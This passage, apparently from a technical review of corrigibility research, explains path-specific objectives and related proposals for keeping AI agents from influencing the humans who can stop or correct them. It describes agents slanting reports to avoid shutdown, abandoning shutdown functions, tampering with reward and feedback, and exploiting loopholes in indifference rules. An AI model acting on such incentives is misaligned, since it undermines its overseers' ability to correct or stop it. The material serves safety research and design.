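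In the stop button example, the correction gives a stopped agent the score it would have got by continuing. The three choices then score 10, 9 and 11.5, the same as with the disconnected button, and the agent works carefully. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an earlier post on the idea, concluded that the modified AI would act as if it were certain the explosives would not go off, and the post's author agreed. The commenter also doubted that this would help much, because the AI would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other ways to shut it down that the correction did not cover.

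A path-specific agent plans for being stopped, using the probability of a stop under the default. Suppose the agent can save its work in advance, which lowers its score by 0.5, and the saved work is worth 3 if the operator stops it. Saving does not affect her decision. With a plain report as the default, ordinary work scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 6 with saving and 5 without, so the agent does better by saving. Under Armstrong's correction, the same work scores 9.5 with saving and 10 without. Anything that reduces the loss from a stop also reduces the compensation for it, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

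Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes a more serious version of this flaw and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. If an AI makes its own shutdown go badly, the compensation rises to match, so an AI that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Recalculating the compensation at every step, without building it into the utility function, instead makes the AI disagree with the figure its future self will use, much as the barging agent ranks the same actions differently before and after the barge.

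### Ignoring a channel

The closest precursor to path-specific objectives is a 2016 post by Taylor and Olah, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. They want an agent to choose an action A that leads to a good outcome C, while ignoring any effect A has on C through a third variable B, such as a button press. Their rule uses two probability distributions over actions, d and d′. B responds to an action drawn from d, and C then depends on that value of B and a separate action drawn from d′. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ achieves a higher expected score than d itself when B responds to d.

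The agent's own behaviour is therefore the default. In the running example, careful work is the only solution. If the agent works carefully, the operator stops it with probability 0.3, and at that probability the three choices score 7, 6 and 7.9. The score for careful work is also its real expected reward, which was not true when the default was a plain report on ordinary work.

Sometimes no single action is optimal, as Taylor and Olah show with a small game. The AI can shut down at once, press its own button and then shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the score is the number of paperclips. If someone does, shutting down at once scores 10, pressing the button and then shutting down scores 5, and the other two actions score 0. If the AI shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and making ten paperclips would have scored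 higher. But making ten paperclips causes the human to press the button, and then shutting down at once would have scored higher. The only solution is to shut down at once with probability one half and make ten paperclips with probability one half.

The solution scores 5 under the rule, but its real utility is always 0. If the AI shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips, and if it makes paperclips, the human presses the button and the paperclips count for nothing. The rule gives the higher score because it combines each action with button presses that the other action caused. Taylor and Olah also tried a ten-step version of the game and could not find an alternative rule that stopped the AI from making paperclips after a press and was reflectively stable, meaning the AI would have no incentive to replace it.

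A commenter on the post raised a simpler objection. Suppose an AI sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if there is a press, a staple is worth 1 if there is none, and anything else is worth 0. The AI cannot influence the button, so it should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average value of 1.5. But Taylor and Olah's rule draws the button press independently of the coin the AI has seen. The AI therefore always treats a press as 50% likely and makes a paperclip every time, for an average value of only 1. The rule makes the AI ignore useful evidence about the button as well as its own influence on it.

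The path-specific objective handles this case correctly because it keeps the noise the same under both actions. The coin that came up heads in the real world also comes up heads in the counterfactual world where the AI takes the default action, so the button press still matches it. To use this objective, the designer must work out what would have happened on that same occasion under the default action, which is harder than knowing how often something happens.

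In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong suggests a different rule. An ordinary agent with evidence e weighs each value b of the channel by P(b | a, e), its probability given the action. Armstrong replaces this with P(b | e), which does not depend on the action being scored. The agent then maximises

Σ U(c) · P(c | b, a, e) · P(b | e),

summed over all b and c. This rule does respond to the coin, since the coin is part of the evidence. It still needs an assumption about which actions lie behind P(b | e), and unlike Taylor and Olah's rule, it takes them from a distribution that the agent does not optimise.

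A commenter found a loophole in Armstrong's rule three years later. The AI can buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to press the button if the ticket loses. The rule leaves the overall probability of a press unchanged, but if nobody presses the button, the ticket must have won, so the arrangement looks to the AI like a way to make winning more likely. Arbital describes the same trick with an asteroid. The AI commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits the Earth, and treats an unpressed button as protection against the impact.

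The trick works because, in P(c | b, a, e), the state of the button is evidence about the lottery. A path-specific objective sets the operator's decision by an intervention, so the decision is not evidence about the lottery. The ticket's own noise term determines whether it wins, whatever the value of H, so the agent earns no more by buying the ticket and rigging the button than by only buying the ticket.

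Farquhar and colleagues say that Taylor and Olah's rule is a special case of the path-specific objective. They extend the rule to several time steps and to delicate and robust states that affect each other. One objection to Armstrong's rule also applies to their version. If the assumed actions are random ones that would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent plans as though nobody will press it and puts no effort into checking whether somebody has.

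## Choosing what the human is assumed to decide

A path-specific objective scores each action against a human decision that may never happen, so the designer has to specify that decision. The stop-button example used the decision the operator would have made after a plain report on ordinary work. Other assumed decisions would also have removed the reward for slanting the report, but some would have led the agent to work too little or prepare badly. The baseline is the default action, policy or rule that determines the assumed decision.

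### Three kinds of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues consider a policy baseline the most principled option. The designer picks a policy they trust, works out how the human would respond if the agent followed it, and uses that response to score every action. The policy need not be a good one. Farquhar and colleagues used random recommendations in a simulated recommender system. For a stop button, the trusted policy could be to pass on an unedited log of the work. A policy baseline suits a decision that depends on what the agent shows the human, such as whether to stop the agent after a report. But it requires the most knowledge, because the designer has to predict what the human would have done in a history that did not happen.

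With a state baseline, the designer writes a rule for how the delicate state changes by itself, instead of imagining a policy. In the recommender, the rule was that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. A similar rule would suit a finance committee that vetoes few requests in January and many in December, and the designer could base it on records from before the agent was introduced. The designer has to know how the committee tends to behave, but not why. The rule becomes unreliable if the agent's requests are much larger than those in the records.

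The simplest baseline keeps the delicate state at its present value. The designer needs a record of that value and some confidence that it would not have changed much. This works well for a standing veto, such as a manager's rule against purchases above $1,000. She will probably still forbid them tomorrow, and if the agent assumes this when it plans, it gains nothing by talking her out of it.

A fixed value works badly for a stop button. The button's present state is "not pressed", so holding it there means assuming that the operator never presses it. The designer could instead fix the operator's standards, meaning how bad a report has to be before she stops the agent. But her decision also depends on the report, so the report needs a default too. Otherwise the agent can still gain by slanting the report.

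### Keeping the agent's action out of the baseline

The assumed decision must not depend on the agent's action, or on anything the action affects. If the designer fills in the decision the human would really make after each action, the objective becomes ordinary expected reward, and the agent again has an incentive to influence the human's decision.

The dependence can be indirect. Suppose the agent handles many tasks a week and plans two weeks ahead. For the first week, the designer assumes that the operator lets the agent continue with probability 0.5. For the second, the designer uses the rate at which the operator actually let it continue in the first. If the agent slants its reports in the first week, it scores only 4 per task, but the operator lets it continue nine times in ten. The designer then assumes 0.9 for the second week, so careful work that week scores 12 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 10.3,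 for a total of 14.3. Careful work in both weeks scores 5.5 and then 7.9, for a total of 13.4. The agent therefore does best by slanting its reports in the first week, although neither week's score rewards it for changing a decision in that week.

The baseline can still start from the current state at every decision, as it does in the barging example. But when Farquhar and colleagues score this week's action, they assume the decisions next week that would have followed this week's default. In the reporting example, the agent choosing its first report would use 0.5 for both weeks. Careful work throughout would then score 11, and slanting the first report would score 9.5.

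### How the choice changes the running example

Let q be the assumed probability that the operator lets the agent continue. The plain report on ordinary work then scores 10q, the slanted report 10q − 1 and careful work 12q − 0.5. Slanting is always 1 point worse than reporting plainly. Careful work beats ordinary work only if

12q − 0.5 > 10q,

which means that q has to exceed 0.25.

The table compares several baselines, including a new one in which the agent sends no report. This silence alarms the operator so much that she lets the agent continue only one time in five.

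| Baseline | q | Plain report | Slanted report | Careful work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always stops the agent | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Ordinary work, plain report |
| No report | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | Ordinary work, plain report |
| Plain report | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | Careful work |
| Slanted report | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 10.3 | Careful work |
| She always lets it continue | 1 | 10 | 9 | 11.5 | Careful work |

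Even a slanted report works as a default here. The objective scores every action as if that report had misled the operator, so the agent gains nothing by misleading her itself.

A strict baseline causes more trouble. An agent that assumes the human will certainly stop it has no reason to work well, since care lowers its reward by 0.5 and the work will never earn anything, even though the real operator would have rewarded the effort. If a designer assumes the strictest possible human out of caution, the agent will be honest but its work will be mediocre.

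A single number is enough in this example because nothing else about the reward is random. If the operator tends to stop the agent on days when the work is worth less anyway, the designer has to know which days she would have stopped it, as well as how often.

### Earlier designs as baseline choices

Farquhar and colleagues interpret several earlier proposals as baselines. Most were meant to stop an agent from tampering with the source of its reward, which is often a person's judgement. Their interpretation mostly agrees with the original papers, but those papers attach conditions that matter for human decisions.

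**Counterfactual reward functions** use a policy baseline. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). If an agent must maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own and put it there. If it must instead maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one.

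*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it to favour diamonds. The agent can also change the function itself. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both objects and collects both. The counterfactual agent works out which function it would have had if it had walked to the user and stayed there, so it collects diamonds.

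This agent may still have an incentive to influence the user to learn what she would have said. Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a possible result. They also assume that the reward function affects only the agent's score and later choices, not the world directly. A stop button does affect the world directly, so a designer needs the more general path-specific version for it.

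**Frozen preference models** hold the delicate state fixed. The recommender proposal in *Agent Incentives* is to learn a model of a user's preferences, stop updating it, and reward the agent according to the frozen model. If the user later takes up a new hobby on her own, the model won't reflect it. Updating the model would capture the hobby, but also any changes in her preferences that the agent had caused.

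**Current-reward-function optimisation** is also a fixed-state baseline. The agent judges every simulated future by the reward function it has now, even if it expects a different one later. Everitt and colleagues show that this is not enough, because an agent that expects its future self to act on a changed reward function has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid, it therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks. The incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions under its current reward function. It then gathers diamonds without avoiding the user or tampering.

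The same gap can appear with a stop button. If the designer fixes the operator's decision in the reward but lets her real decision determine what the agent expects to do next, a path remains:

agent's action → her decision → agent's later actions → reward

**Decoupled approval** is the least obvious case. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns from a supervisor's ratings and can corrupt them. At each step, their algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training applies the rating only to the rated action.

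To see why this helps, suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1, while a tampering action deserves −1 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates what the agent just did, tampering gets 9 and honesty gets 1. Now suppose the action being rated and the action that affects the rating are drawn independently, and the agent chooses each action half the time. Both ratings then rise by 5 on average, to 6 for honesty and 4 for tampering, so honesty still rates 2 points higher.

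Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own. The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every rating, but persuasion rarely does that. If the agent convinces its supervisor that slanted reports are better, she will raise her ratings only for those reports. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic forms of corruption.

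Using the agent's own policy also makes the baseline change during training. Farquhar and colleagues advise against this because the standard proofs that training settles on an optimal policy would no longer apply. Uesato and colleagues give a separate proof for their version of Q-learning, but it requires the algorithm to correct for how often the supervisor rates each action. Without that correction, the algorithm can settle on tampering.

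An experiment tested decoupling in a simulated 3D world where the agent could move the blocks that stored its feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent trained with policy gradients on approval of each single action tampered in 18%. Decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained on rewards it could not corrupt. Most of the improvement therefore came from using approval of single actions rather than from decoupling. A trained network stood in for the supervisor, so there was no person for the agent to persuade.

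### Planning for a human who is not there

An agent may prepare for the wrong future if the human's decision differs from the one it assumed. In a mild example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent using its current reward function may push rocks into the goal area, then, after a correction, drag them out again to make room for diamonds.

A constructed example shows the drawback. An agent can propose a routine database change, worth 10 if the manager approves it, or a full migration, worth 13 if she approves it. She vetoes the routine change 10% of the time and the migration 30% of the time. She reviews the work halfway through, and vetoing the migration at that point leaves damage to repair. The agent can book a repair crew for 1 when it submits the plan, or call one for 4 after a veto. Because the routine change is the default, the objective assumes a 10% chance of a veto whichever plan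 the agent proposes.

| Plan | Path-specific score | Real expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Routine change | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Migration, crew booked in advance | 0.9 × 13 − 1 = 10.7 | 0.7 × 13 − 1 = 8.1 |
| Migration, crew called after a veto | 0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 4 = 11.3 | 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 4 = 7.9 |

The path-specific agent proposes the migration without booking a crew, and actually earns 7.9 points. An ordinary agent would have proposed the routine change and earned 9. Of the 1.1 points lost, 0.9 comes from choosing a plan the manager often vetoes, and 0.2 comes from preparing badly.

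Letting the agent re-plan at each step only partly solves this problem. Once it sees a veto, it can stop assuming approval and call the crew. If it could not re-plan and the mess took away 6 points, it would score only 7.3. But re-planning cannot bring back the chance to book the crew for fewer points, and some early mistakes take far more than 3 points to repair.

The designer can also make the agent prepare for both decisions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare two ways to make an agent indifferent to a shutdown request. Under utility indifference, the agent has no reason to prepare for a stop, such as by saving its work in the earlier example, and it may even build other agents that will not shut down. Under causal indifference, which they treat as a path-specific objective, the agent gives fixed weight to both possibilities. In the database example, equal weights would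 make a late call cost 2 on average, so the agent would book the crew for 1. Fixed weights still differ from the real odds, so an agent whose manager almost never objects would waste money on repair crews.

A more precise remedy is to separate prediction from scoring. The agent chooses its proposal using the assumed decision, then chooses its preparations using an accurate forecast. If it forecasts a 30% chance of a veto, it books the crew and earns 8.1. However, the forecast must leave out any effect of the preparations on the manager. If seeing the booking reassured her and cut the chance of a veto from 30% to 20%, the agent would gain 1.3 from the reassurance alone and would again have an incentive to influence her. The designer therefore needs a second baseline for the preparations.

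None of these remedies recovers the 0.9 lost by proposing the migration. The ordinary agent avoids that plan because the manager will probably veto it. The path-specific agent cannot take her likely veto into account, because if it could gain by making proposals she is more likely to approve, it could also gain by making her more likely to approve a given proposal. She can still veto the migration, but if the designer wants to discourage the agent from proposing such plans, the reward has to reflect what is wrong with them.

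### Who may choose the default

The choice of default policy can determine whose judgement counts. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with an agent that asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The mother and father answer independently, and each is equally likely to choose either career. The father is closer, so an ordinary learner asks him and expects a reward of 5.2. The default policy walks to the mother, which makes her answer the correct one by definition. Judged by her answers, the ordinary learner earns 2.45, while the counterfactual agent, which asks her, earns 5.0. If the default policy had walked to the father, the ordinary learner would have been right to ask him.

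Workplace defaults involve similar choices. An agent's owner may prefer a baseline with few stops, because it encourages ambitious work, while the operator may prefer one with more stops, so that the agent prepares for them. Even a plain report isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide which facts it contains. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and the choice of default seems no easier.

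The operator has a strong claim to choose the baseline, because it stands in for her own decision. But the agent may also affect other people. Carey and Everitt, writing about control of AI systems in general, note that users can make harmful requests, so designers have to limit what users control. They suggest that a democratic process may be better, though it could also produce inappropriate requests. For an agent that serves the public, this reasoning would support letting an outside body approve the baseline, at least where the owner and the operator want different things.

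Whoever has the right to choose the default should do so before the agent starts work. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. The same problem arises if the operator can revise the default during a task, because the agent may then gain by influencing the revision. The operator can safely change the default between tasks only if the agent's score on the current task does not depend on the next choice.

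## Estimating the objective from data or simulation

In the examples so far, the designer knew how the operator responds to every report. In practice the designer has to estimate this, and a path-specific objective is harder to estimate than ordinary expected reward. To estimate the ordinary reward for slanting, the designer can let the agent slant many reports and average the results. To estimate the path-specific score this way, the designer would need trials in which the agent slants the report but the operator makes the decision she would have made after a plain one.

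No single trial can show this, because the designer can only find out what the operator would decide after the plain report by giving it to her, and then she is no longer someone who has read only the slanted one. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such a quantity a cross-world counterfactual, because it assigns two values to the same action at once. They allow a rare exception when a subject can receive both treatments in turn, but this rarely applies to an operator, because she remembers the first report.

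### The one-step case

When the agent makes one choice and the human makes one decision, the designer can still calculate the score by combining two sets of trials. The formula, which comes from Pearl, is

Σ E[R | a, h] · P(h | ā),

summed over the possible decisions h. The first factor is the average reward when the agent takes action a and the human decides h. The second is how often she decides h after the default action ā.

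In the running example's trials of careful work, the average reward is 11.5 when the operator lets the agent continue and −0.5 when she stops it. In trials of the plain report on ordinary work, she stops the agent half the time. The score for careful work is therefore 0.5 × 11.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 5.5, as before, although no trial combined careful work with her response to ordinary work.

The formula depends on two independence assumptions. The first is that, once the agent has acted, nothing else affects both the decision and the reward. If the operator tends to stop tasks that would have failed anyway, estimates based on the tasks she lets through will overstate the action's reward.

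In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) give an example in which such records make the better of two treatments look useless. Physicians give that treatment only to the oldest fifth of their patients, who do not recover under either treatment. With one choice of the example's numbers, the records show a recovery rate of 0% for that treatment and 25% for the alternative, but if each were given to every patient, the rates would be 40% and 20%. A designer who may overrule the operator during tests can avoid this problem by assigning the operator's decisions at random.

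The second assumption connects two different worlds. The reward that action a would bring under decision h must be independent of the decision the human would have made after the default:

R_{a,h} is independent of H_ā.

If the noise terms in the causal model are independent of one another, the designer can multiply a reward measured under one action by a probability measured under another.

The trials also have to include every decision that matters. If the operator never stops the agent after a slanted report, the designer has no data on the reward in that case and would have to force some stops to measure it.

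### When a variable reaches the reward by two routes

Farquhar and colleagues warn that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects their method uses. They rely on a result from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, in which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) ask what an investigator could calculate from every possible experiment on the variables in a diagram.

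Experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if the action affects some variable W along a kept path and W then affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut path. They can if the diagram has no such variable and the noise terms are independent. The restatement of this condition by Farquhar and colleagues contains an extra "no" that reverses it. Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it has to take its value under the new action along the kept path and its value under the default along the cut path.

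Their medical example concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both medicines affect survival. An investigator might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This question is unanswerable because pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

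The answer is hard to estimate because it depends on the witness's value under both actions on the same occasion. Avin and colleagues construct two models that give the same results in every experiment. In both, a yes/no variable is "yes" two-thirds of the time under one action and one-third under the other. Changing the action changes the variable every time in the first model, but only one time in three in the second.

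Work quality can cause the same problem for a stop button, because it affects the reward both directly and through the operator's decision, and the designer wants to keep only the direct path. In the running example, the agent's action determines the quality, so the designer knows what the quality would be under either action. When quality also depends on luck, the designer knows only how often each action produces good work.

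### An example in which the best action is unknown

Suppose an agent can write a program in its usual language or a new one, and the program works half the time in either language. Let S be 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. The operator tests the program and approves it exactly when it works. The agent earns 1 if the program works and the operator approves it.

Because the usual language is the default, the path-specific objective scores the new language using the program the agent actually writes, but with the approval that a program in the usual language would have received. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if both programs would have worked on that task. The designer also gives the new language a bonus of 0.2. Experiments show how often each language works, but not how often both would work on the same task.

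| How success in the two languages is related | Chance that both programs work | Score for the new language | Score for the usual language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks succeed in both | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Success in one is independent of success in the other | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Every task succeeds in exactly one | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The new language is best in the first row and the usual language is best in the other two. More trials of either language won't show which is best, since all three rows predict the same results. An ordinary reward maximiser does not face this problem. The operator approves the working programs, so the new language really earns 0.7 on average in every row.

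Assuming that the noise terms are independent does not help here either, because that assumption concerns different variables, and the missing fact is how one variable, S, responds to two actions. Knowledge of the tasks would help. If the designer knows that the new language works on every task where the usual one does, the first row must be correct.

Whether the problem arises also depends on the form of the reward. Avin and colleagues note that it does not arise in linear models. If the reward were the sum of S and the approval instead of requiring both, its average before the bonus would be 1 in all three rows, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages.

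Farquhar and colleagues concede that estimates of the objective will sometimes be inaccurate. A wrong assumption can make the agent choose the wrong language, but it does not restore the incentive to influence the operator, because the assumed approval still does not depend on the agent's choice.

### The dispute over assumptions between worlds

Even in the one-step case, the assumption about R_{a,h} and H_ā is controversial because no experiment on the action, the decision and the reward can test it. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid argued against basing causal inference on counterfactual assumptions that data cannot refute. Defenders replied that it is hard to imagine a realistic process in which the testable assumptions hold but this one fails.

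Robins and colleagues answer with a hypothetical pair of studies on river blindness. In a randomised trial, researchers decide who gets the drug ivermectin, and a clinic treats a side effect that can damage the eyes. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug and have no clinic. People who readily accept medical care are more likely to take the drug outside the trial and more likely to use the clinic inside it. Their attitude therefore connects the drug choice they would make outside the trial with the eyesight they would have inside it. Yet it is not a common cause of drug use and eyesight within either study, so an investigator who looks for one there will find none.

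A similar problem can arise with an operator. In a constructed example, half of all operators are thorough and half are hurried. By default, the agent works alone. Thorough operators always stop it, hurried ones never do, and it earns 9 if it finishes. The agent could instead consult the operator about details while a colleague oversees the task and stops it at random half the time. It then earns 12 for finishing if the operator is thorough and 8 if the operator is hurried. A stopped task earns nothing in either case.

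The average reward for a finished task after a consultation is 10, and operators let the agent continue half the time under the default. The one-step formula therefore gives consulting a score of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 4.5 for working alone. But the operators who would have let the agent continue are all hurried, so the correct score for consulting is 0.5 × 8 = 4, and working alone is better.

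Assigning stops at random would not expose the error, because finished tasks would still earn 10 on average after a consultation. The designer has to realise that operators' thoroughness matters and record it. Calculated separately, the scores are 0 for thorough operators and 8 for hurried ones, which average 4.

Robins and colleagues conclude that "the true causal graph" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the graph includes the assumptions between worlds. They accept that a clean experiment could reasonably increase confidence in those assumptions, but it would not replace careful thought about how the data arose. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also warns that estimates of path-specific effects may often be biased because causal mechanisms interact in subtle ways.

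One can answer the critics by simulating the human, calculating bounds, or splitting the agent's action into parts. Each approach requires different knowledge of the human.

### Simulating the human

In a simulator, the designer can run the default action, save the simulated human's decision, then rerun the same situation with a new action and substitute the saved decision. Farquhar and colleagues argue that cross-world assumptions are acceptable in simulations because the designer writes the mechanisms and controls the random numbers.

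For this to apply to a real operator, the simulator has to represent how the same person would react to each of several alternative reports on the same day. Matching her average stop rates is not enough. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats a counterfactual model as a joint distribution over parallel worlds. Experiments determine the distribution within each world, but several joint distributions can fit the same results.

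A programmer can make this choice by accident. The forum post *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* describes how one yes/no variable can depend on another through a random mixture of four functions: always yes, always no, copy and reverse. Different mixtures can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, and an engineer could physically build any of them. In the programming example, a simulator that reuses one random number for both languages might produce the first row of the table, while one that draws a new number for each would produce the second.

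Simulating the operator with a language model also requires deciding what to hold fixed when the report changes. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness. Reusing the same random draws with a changed report may not preserve anything meaningful about the simulated person, because those draws have no fixed connection to the text's meaning.

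*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes using a higher-level description of the action. The method first estimates the hidden randomness from the observed description. It then predicts the description in the new situation and generates an action that fits it. The description might be how cautious an operator's answer was, in which case the method would predict that an operator who was unusually cautious after one report would also be unusually cautious after another.

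The paper also requires the counterfactual predictions, averaged over individuals, to match the results of the corresponding experiment. A simulator that fails this consistency test is wrong, but one that passes may still connect the worlds incorrectly, since all three rows of the programming table would pass. The designer still needs evidence about what stays the same in a person when the report changes.

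### Calculating bounds

A designer who doesn't want to assume anything about the connection can calculate the range of possible scores. Robins and Richardson derived exact bounds for the case where the decision and the reward each take only two values. For each decision h, the chance that the human would choose h after the default and that action a would earn a reward of 1 under h is at least

max(0, P(H_ā = h) + P(R_{a,h} = 1) − 1)

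and at most

min(P(H_ā = h), P(R_{a,h} = 1)).

Adding these limits over the possible decisions gives the limits on the score.

Suppose the default is ordinary work, and the operator lets the agent continue half the time after it. A careful agent that continues succeeds 80% of the time. Success earns 1, and failing or being stopped earns 0. The one-step formula gives careful work a score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Without the assumption linking the two worlds, that score could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If ordinary work succeeds 50% of the time when allowed to continue, the default scores 0.25, so careful work is better even without the assumption. If ordinary work succeeds 70% of the time, the default scores 0.35, and the better choice is uncertain without the assumption.

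Bounds require the least knowledge of the human, since the designer needs only her stop rate after the default. But when the ranges overlap, the bounds can't determine which action is better. One cautious policy is to choose the action with the highest lower bound. In the programming example, that is the usual language, which is certain to score 0.5, while the new one might score only 0.2.

Data from other settings can narrow a designer's uncertainty about the ordinary effects of actions. Park and Lee derive limits on rewards in a new environment from data collected elsewhere, then discard actions that cannot be the best. A designer might apply this method to records from one team of operators before deploying an agent with another. The method's performance guarantee holds only if the limits are valid, so the designer would need to know which parts of the operators' behaviour carry over to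 the new team.

### Splitting the action into parts

Robins and colleagues prefer to turn the question into one that a future experiment could answer. In their example, some smokers in a trial quit, and an investigator wants to know how smoking would affect heart attacks if blood pressure stayed as it would be without smoking. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. Then the answer is the heart-attack rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes.

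This replaces a person in two worlds at once with a person smoking a different kind of cigarette. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can run the trial and check their prediction from the old data. Statisticians call these separable effects.

The obvious way to split an AI agent's behavior is into the work and the report. In a test, the agent could work carefully while the operator receives the plain report on ordinary work. In the running example, the average reward in this test would be 5.5, which is the path-specific score, so an ordinary experiment would measure it.

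The test needs no mathematical model of the operator, because a real person makes the decision. But she must learn about the agent's choice only through the report. If she can also see the careful work in a log, the test no longer measures how she responds to the default. She would have to agree in advance that some reports might not match the work, as patients in a blinded drug trial agree not to know what they are taking. These tests are too slow to score every action during training, but a designer could use them to check a sample of the estimates.

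The consultation example can be tested in the same way. The operator first decides whether to stop the agent, as she would if it worked alone. The agent consults her only after she has decided, because news of the consultation might change her decision. The trial would produce an average reward of 4, showing that the formula's answer of 5 is wrong.

Splitting the action does not help if a recanting witness remains. In the programming example, the choice of language affects both the reward and the operator through the same program, so no part of the choice affects only her.

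### Experiments that sample counterfactuals

Researchers in causal reinforcement learning, which combines causal models with learning by trial and error, have recently studied which counterfactuals an agent can sample directly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which researchers commonly assumed physical experiments could not access.

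*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that experiments can measure some counterfactuals usually thought impossible to measure. The usual impossibility argument assumes that an experiment gives the whole system one value of the action. With counterfactual randomisation, an experimenter gives different mechanisms different values on the same occasion. The trial that sends the operator a default report while the agent does careful work is an example.

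Park and Lee extend the idea to agents that learn which of these combined actions yields the most reward. They require the designer to specify what the experimental equipment can do, because a counterfactual can be defined exactly even if no experiment can produce it. A learning agent could use their approach with an operator only if it controlled the information she received separately from the rest of its action.

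Bareinboim and colleagues describe using the action a decision-maker first intended to take as another source of evidence. A designer could get similar evidence by having an operator write down a provisional decision before she sees the agent's report. If the default is "no report", her note would record the assumed decision for that particular occasion. The designer would have to check that writing it down doesn't change what she does later, for example because she feels bound by it.

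These methods can estimate the objective despite a recanting witness if the experimenter can obtain a second version of the witness. In the programming example, the designer can copy the task, have the agent write a program for it in each language, and show the operator only the one in the usual language. The designer can then see how often both programs work on the same task, and therefore which row of the table is correct.

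A second version of the witness is much harder to obtain when the witness is part of the human. Suppose the agent's behaviour affects the operator's trust, which changes both how readily she stops the agent and how useful her instructions are. The designer wants to keep the benefit of better instructions but remove the reward for making her lenient. This would require knowing, for the same occasion, what instructions she would give at one level of trust and whether she would stop the agent at another. The designer can copy the task but not the operator, so must rely on bounds or on an assumption about how her trust would have differed.

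## Training the agent and testing whether the incentive is gone

Once the designer can estimate what the operator would have decided after the default, the training program has to use that estimate wherever ordinary training would use her real decision. The designer then has to test whether the trained agent stops trying to influence her.

### The training loop

With a simulated operator, each round of training for the stop-button agent has four steps:

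1. Draw a situation, including the number N that measures how easy-going the operator is that day, and run the default action, a plain report on ordinary work.
2. Store the decision she makes.
3. Return to the same situation, let the agent choose an action, and calculate its reward as if she had made the stored decision.
4. Update the agent so that it chooses high-scoring actions more often.

Suppose N is 4 and the agent slants its report. The operator would actually let it continue, and it would earn 9, but the program scores it −1 because she would have stopped it after the default. If N is 7, she would have let it continue after the default, so slanting scores 9, but a plain report would have scored 10. Averaged over all ten values of N, these scores match the ones calculated earlier.

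The next round still starts from the state that the operator's real decision leads to, so the barging agent can observe that the person is already in the river.

When an agent acts repeatedly, many training algorithms use a second network to predict future reward so that they don't have to simulate every episode to the end. If that network learns from ordinary episodes, its predictions reflect the operator's real reactions, and the agent again gains by influencing her.

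*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a simpler procedure that changes the environment once, before training. The algorithm deletes the unwanted arrows from the causal diagram, gives the affected variables a "natural" distribution, and trains the agent in the modified model. The designer doesn't have to replay each situation, but the substituted distribution has to preserve any connection between the human's decision and the rest of the situation, such as the coin flip in the paperclip example.

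### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built two years earlier. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with a single layer of 100 units.

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it samples some users, with loyal types appearing more often, and the recommender picks an article type for each. Users click with a probability equal to their current interest in that type of article. Each click gives the recommender a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them, whether or not they click.

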